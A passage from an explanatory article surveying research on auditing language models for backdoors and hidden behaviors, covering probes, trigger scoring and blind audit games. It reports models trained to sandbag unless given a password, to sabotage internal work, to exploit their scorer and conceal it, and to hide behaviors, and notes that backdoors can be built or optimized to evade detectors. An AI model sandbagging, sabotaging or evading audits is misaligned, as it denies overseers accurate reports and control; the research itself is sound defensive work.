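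A probe can also miss a backdoor because it tests for the wrong feature. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during its initial training. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. Probes that identify the language of a text still classified the triggered activations as English throughout the middle and later layers. Probing for the backdoor's known effect, a change of language, therefore didn't predict the switch, although probing for some other feature might have.

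The comparison method of Haselhorst and colleagues recognized triggers better than it located them. On average, prompts with a trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, even when the trigger was an arbitrary string that an auditor could not have found from the ranking. But harmless prompts that resembled one model's trigger averaged 33 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, higher than the actual triggers of four other models. A defender would therefore have to choose a separate threshold for each model without knowing its trigger.

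### Blind audits

In most of these experiments, the people testing a detector knew which models had backdoors. Blind audits remove that advantage by having one team hide a behavior and another search for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an early example, in which researchers trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this. Several teams discovered the hidden objective, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without those samples failed.

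*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a harder audit, run by the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of one's abilities. The attacking team trained two models to sandbag unless the prompt contained a password, and gave three benign models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The defenders had 160 person-hours, access to the models' activations and a weaker model they knew to be benign.

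The defenders caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three benign ones, so their advantage (the detection rate minus the false accusation rate) was minus 50 percentage points. Probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but the distracting habits also set them off. In a second phase, the defenders could train the models, and their score rose from one correct verdict out of five to two, the same score they would have gotten by accusing every model.

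Removing the behavior was much easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved benign models too, so it was unreliable for detection. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform because of goals they developed in training. The method also requires knowing which task to train on, since training on other tasks did not work.

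*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit in which Anthropic's defenders had more success. Of five versions of Claude, three had learned to sabotage the company's internal work and two were benign. A human auditor reviewed results from about 2,100 automated test conversations and classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated system alone clearly exposed only one saboteur, because the evidence about the other two was hard to find in its summaries.

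That audit was easier because the auditor knew to look for sabotage of Anthropic and nobody had trained the models to hide it. The models also sabotaged some coding tasks unrelated to the company, so the tests didn't have to match the intended trigger closely.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran audits on a larger scale, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviors and had been trained not to confess it. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behavior. When the agent could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which had another model write varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

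Tools that read or altered activations helped less. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one set of models trained on documents describing their behavior, but only from 33.5% to 34.4% on a set trained on example conversations. White-box access can't make an ideal defender worse off, so this result reflects how well the agent used its tools. The success rates overstate how well the agent would find backdoors, since some of the behaviors, such as flattery, appeared in ordinary conversation. Because every model had a hidden behavior, the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms.

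### Backdoors made for testing

Researchers or contest organizers planted every backdoor in these tests, using methods they understood. Some detectors succeed by finding traces of those methods, such as memorized examples or a prominent direction in the activations, and a different method might not leave the same traces. In *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, a company reports that every scanner it could run missed a backdoor it had built to have no learned statistical signature. Someone who knows which detector a defender will use can also optimize a model to evade it.

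Test backdoors can be unrealistically crude. Hughes and colleagues found that their backdoors made models more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks and changed accuracy on one truthfulness benchmark by −7.5 to +10 percentage points. A client might reject such a model without suspecting a backdoor, so a competent attacker would try to avoid these side effects.

Planted behavior can also be harder to detect than behavior that arises on its own. The sandbagging models had been trained directly to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that worked out its own strategy might reveal the plan in its written reasoning, though it might also adapt to the audit. The results of these tests don't give a reliable estimate of how often an audit would catch a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it.
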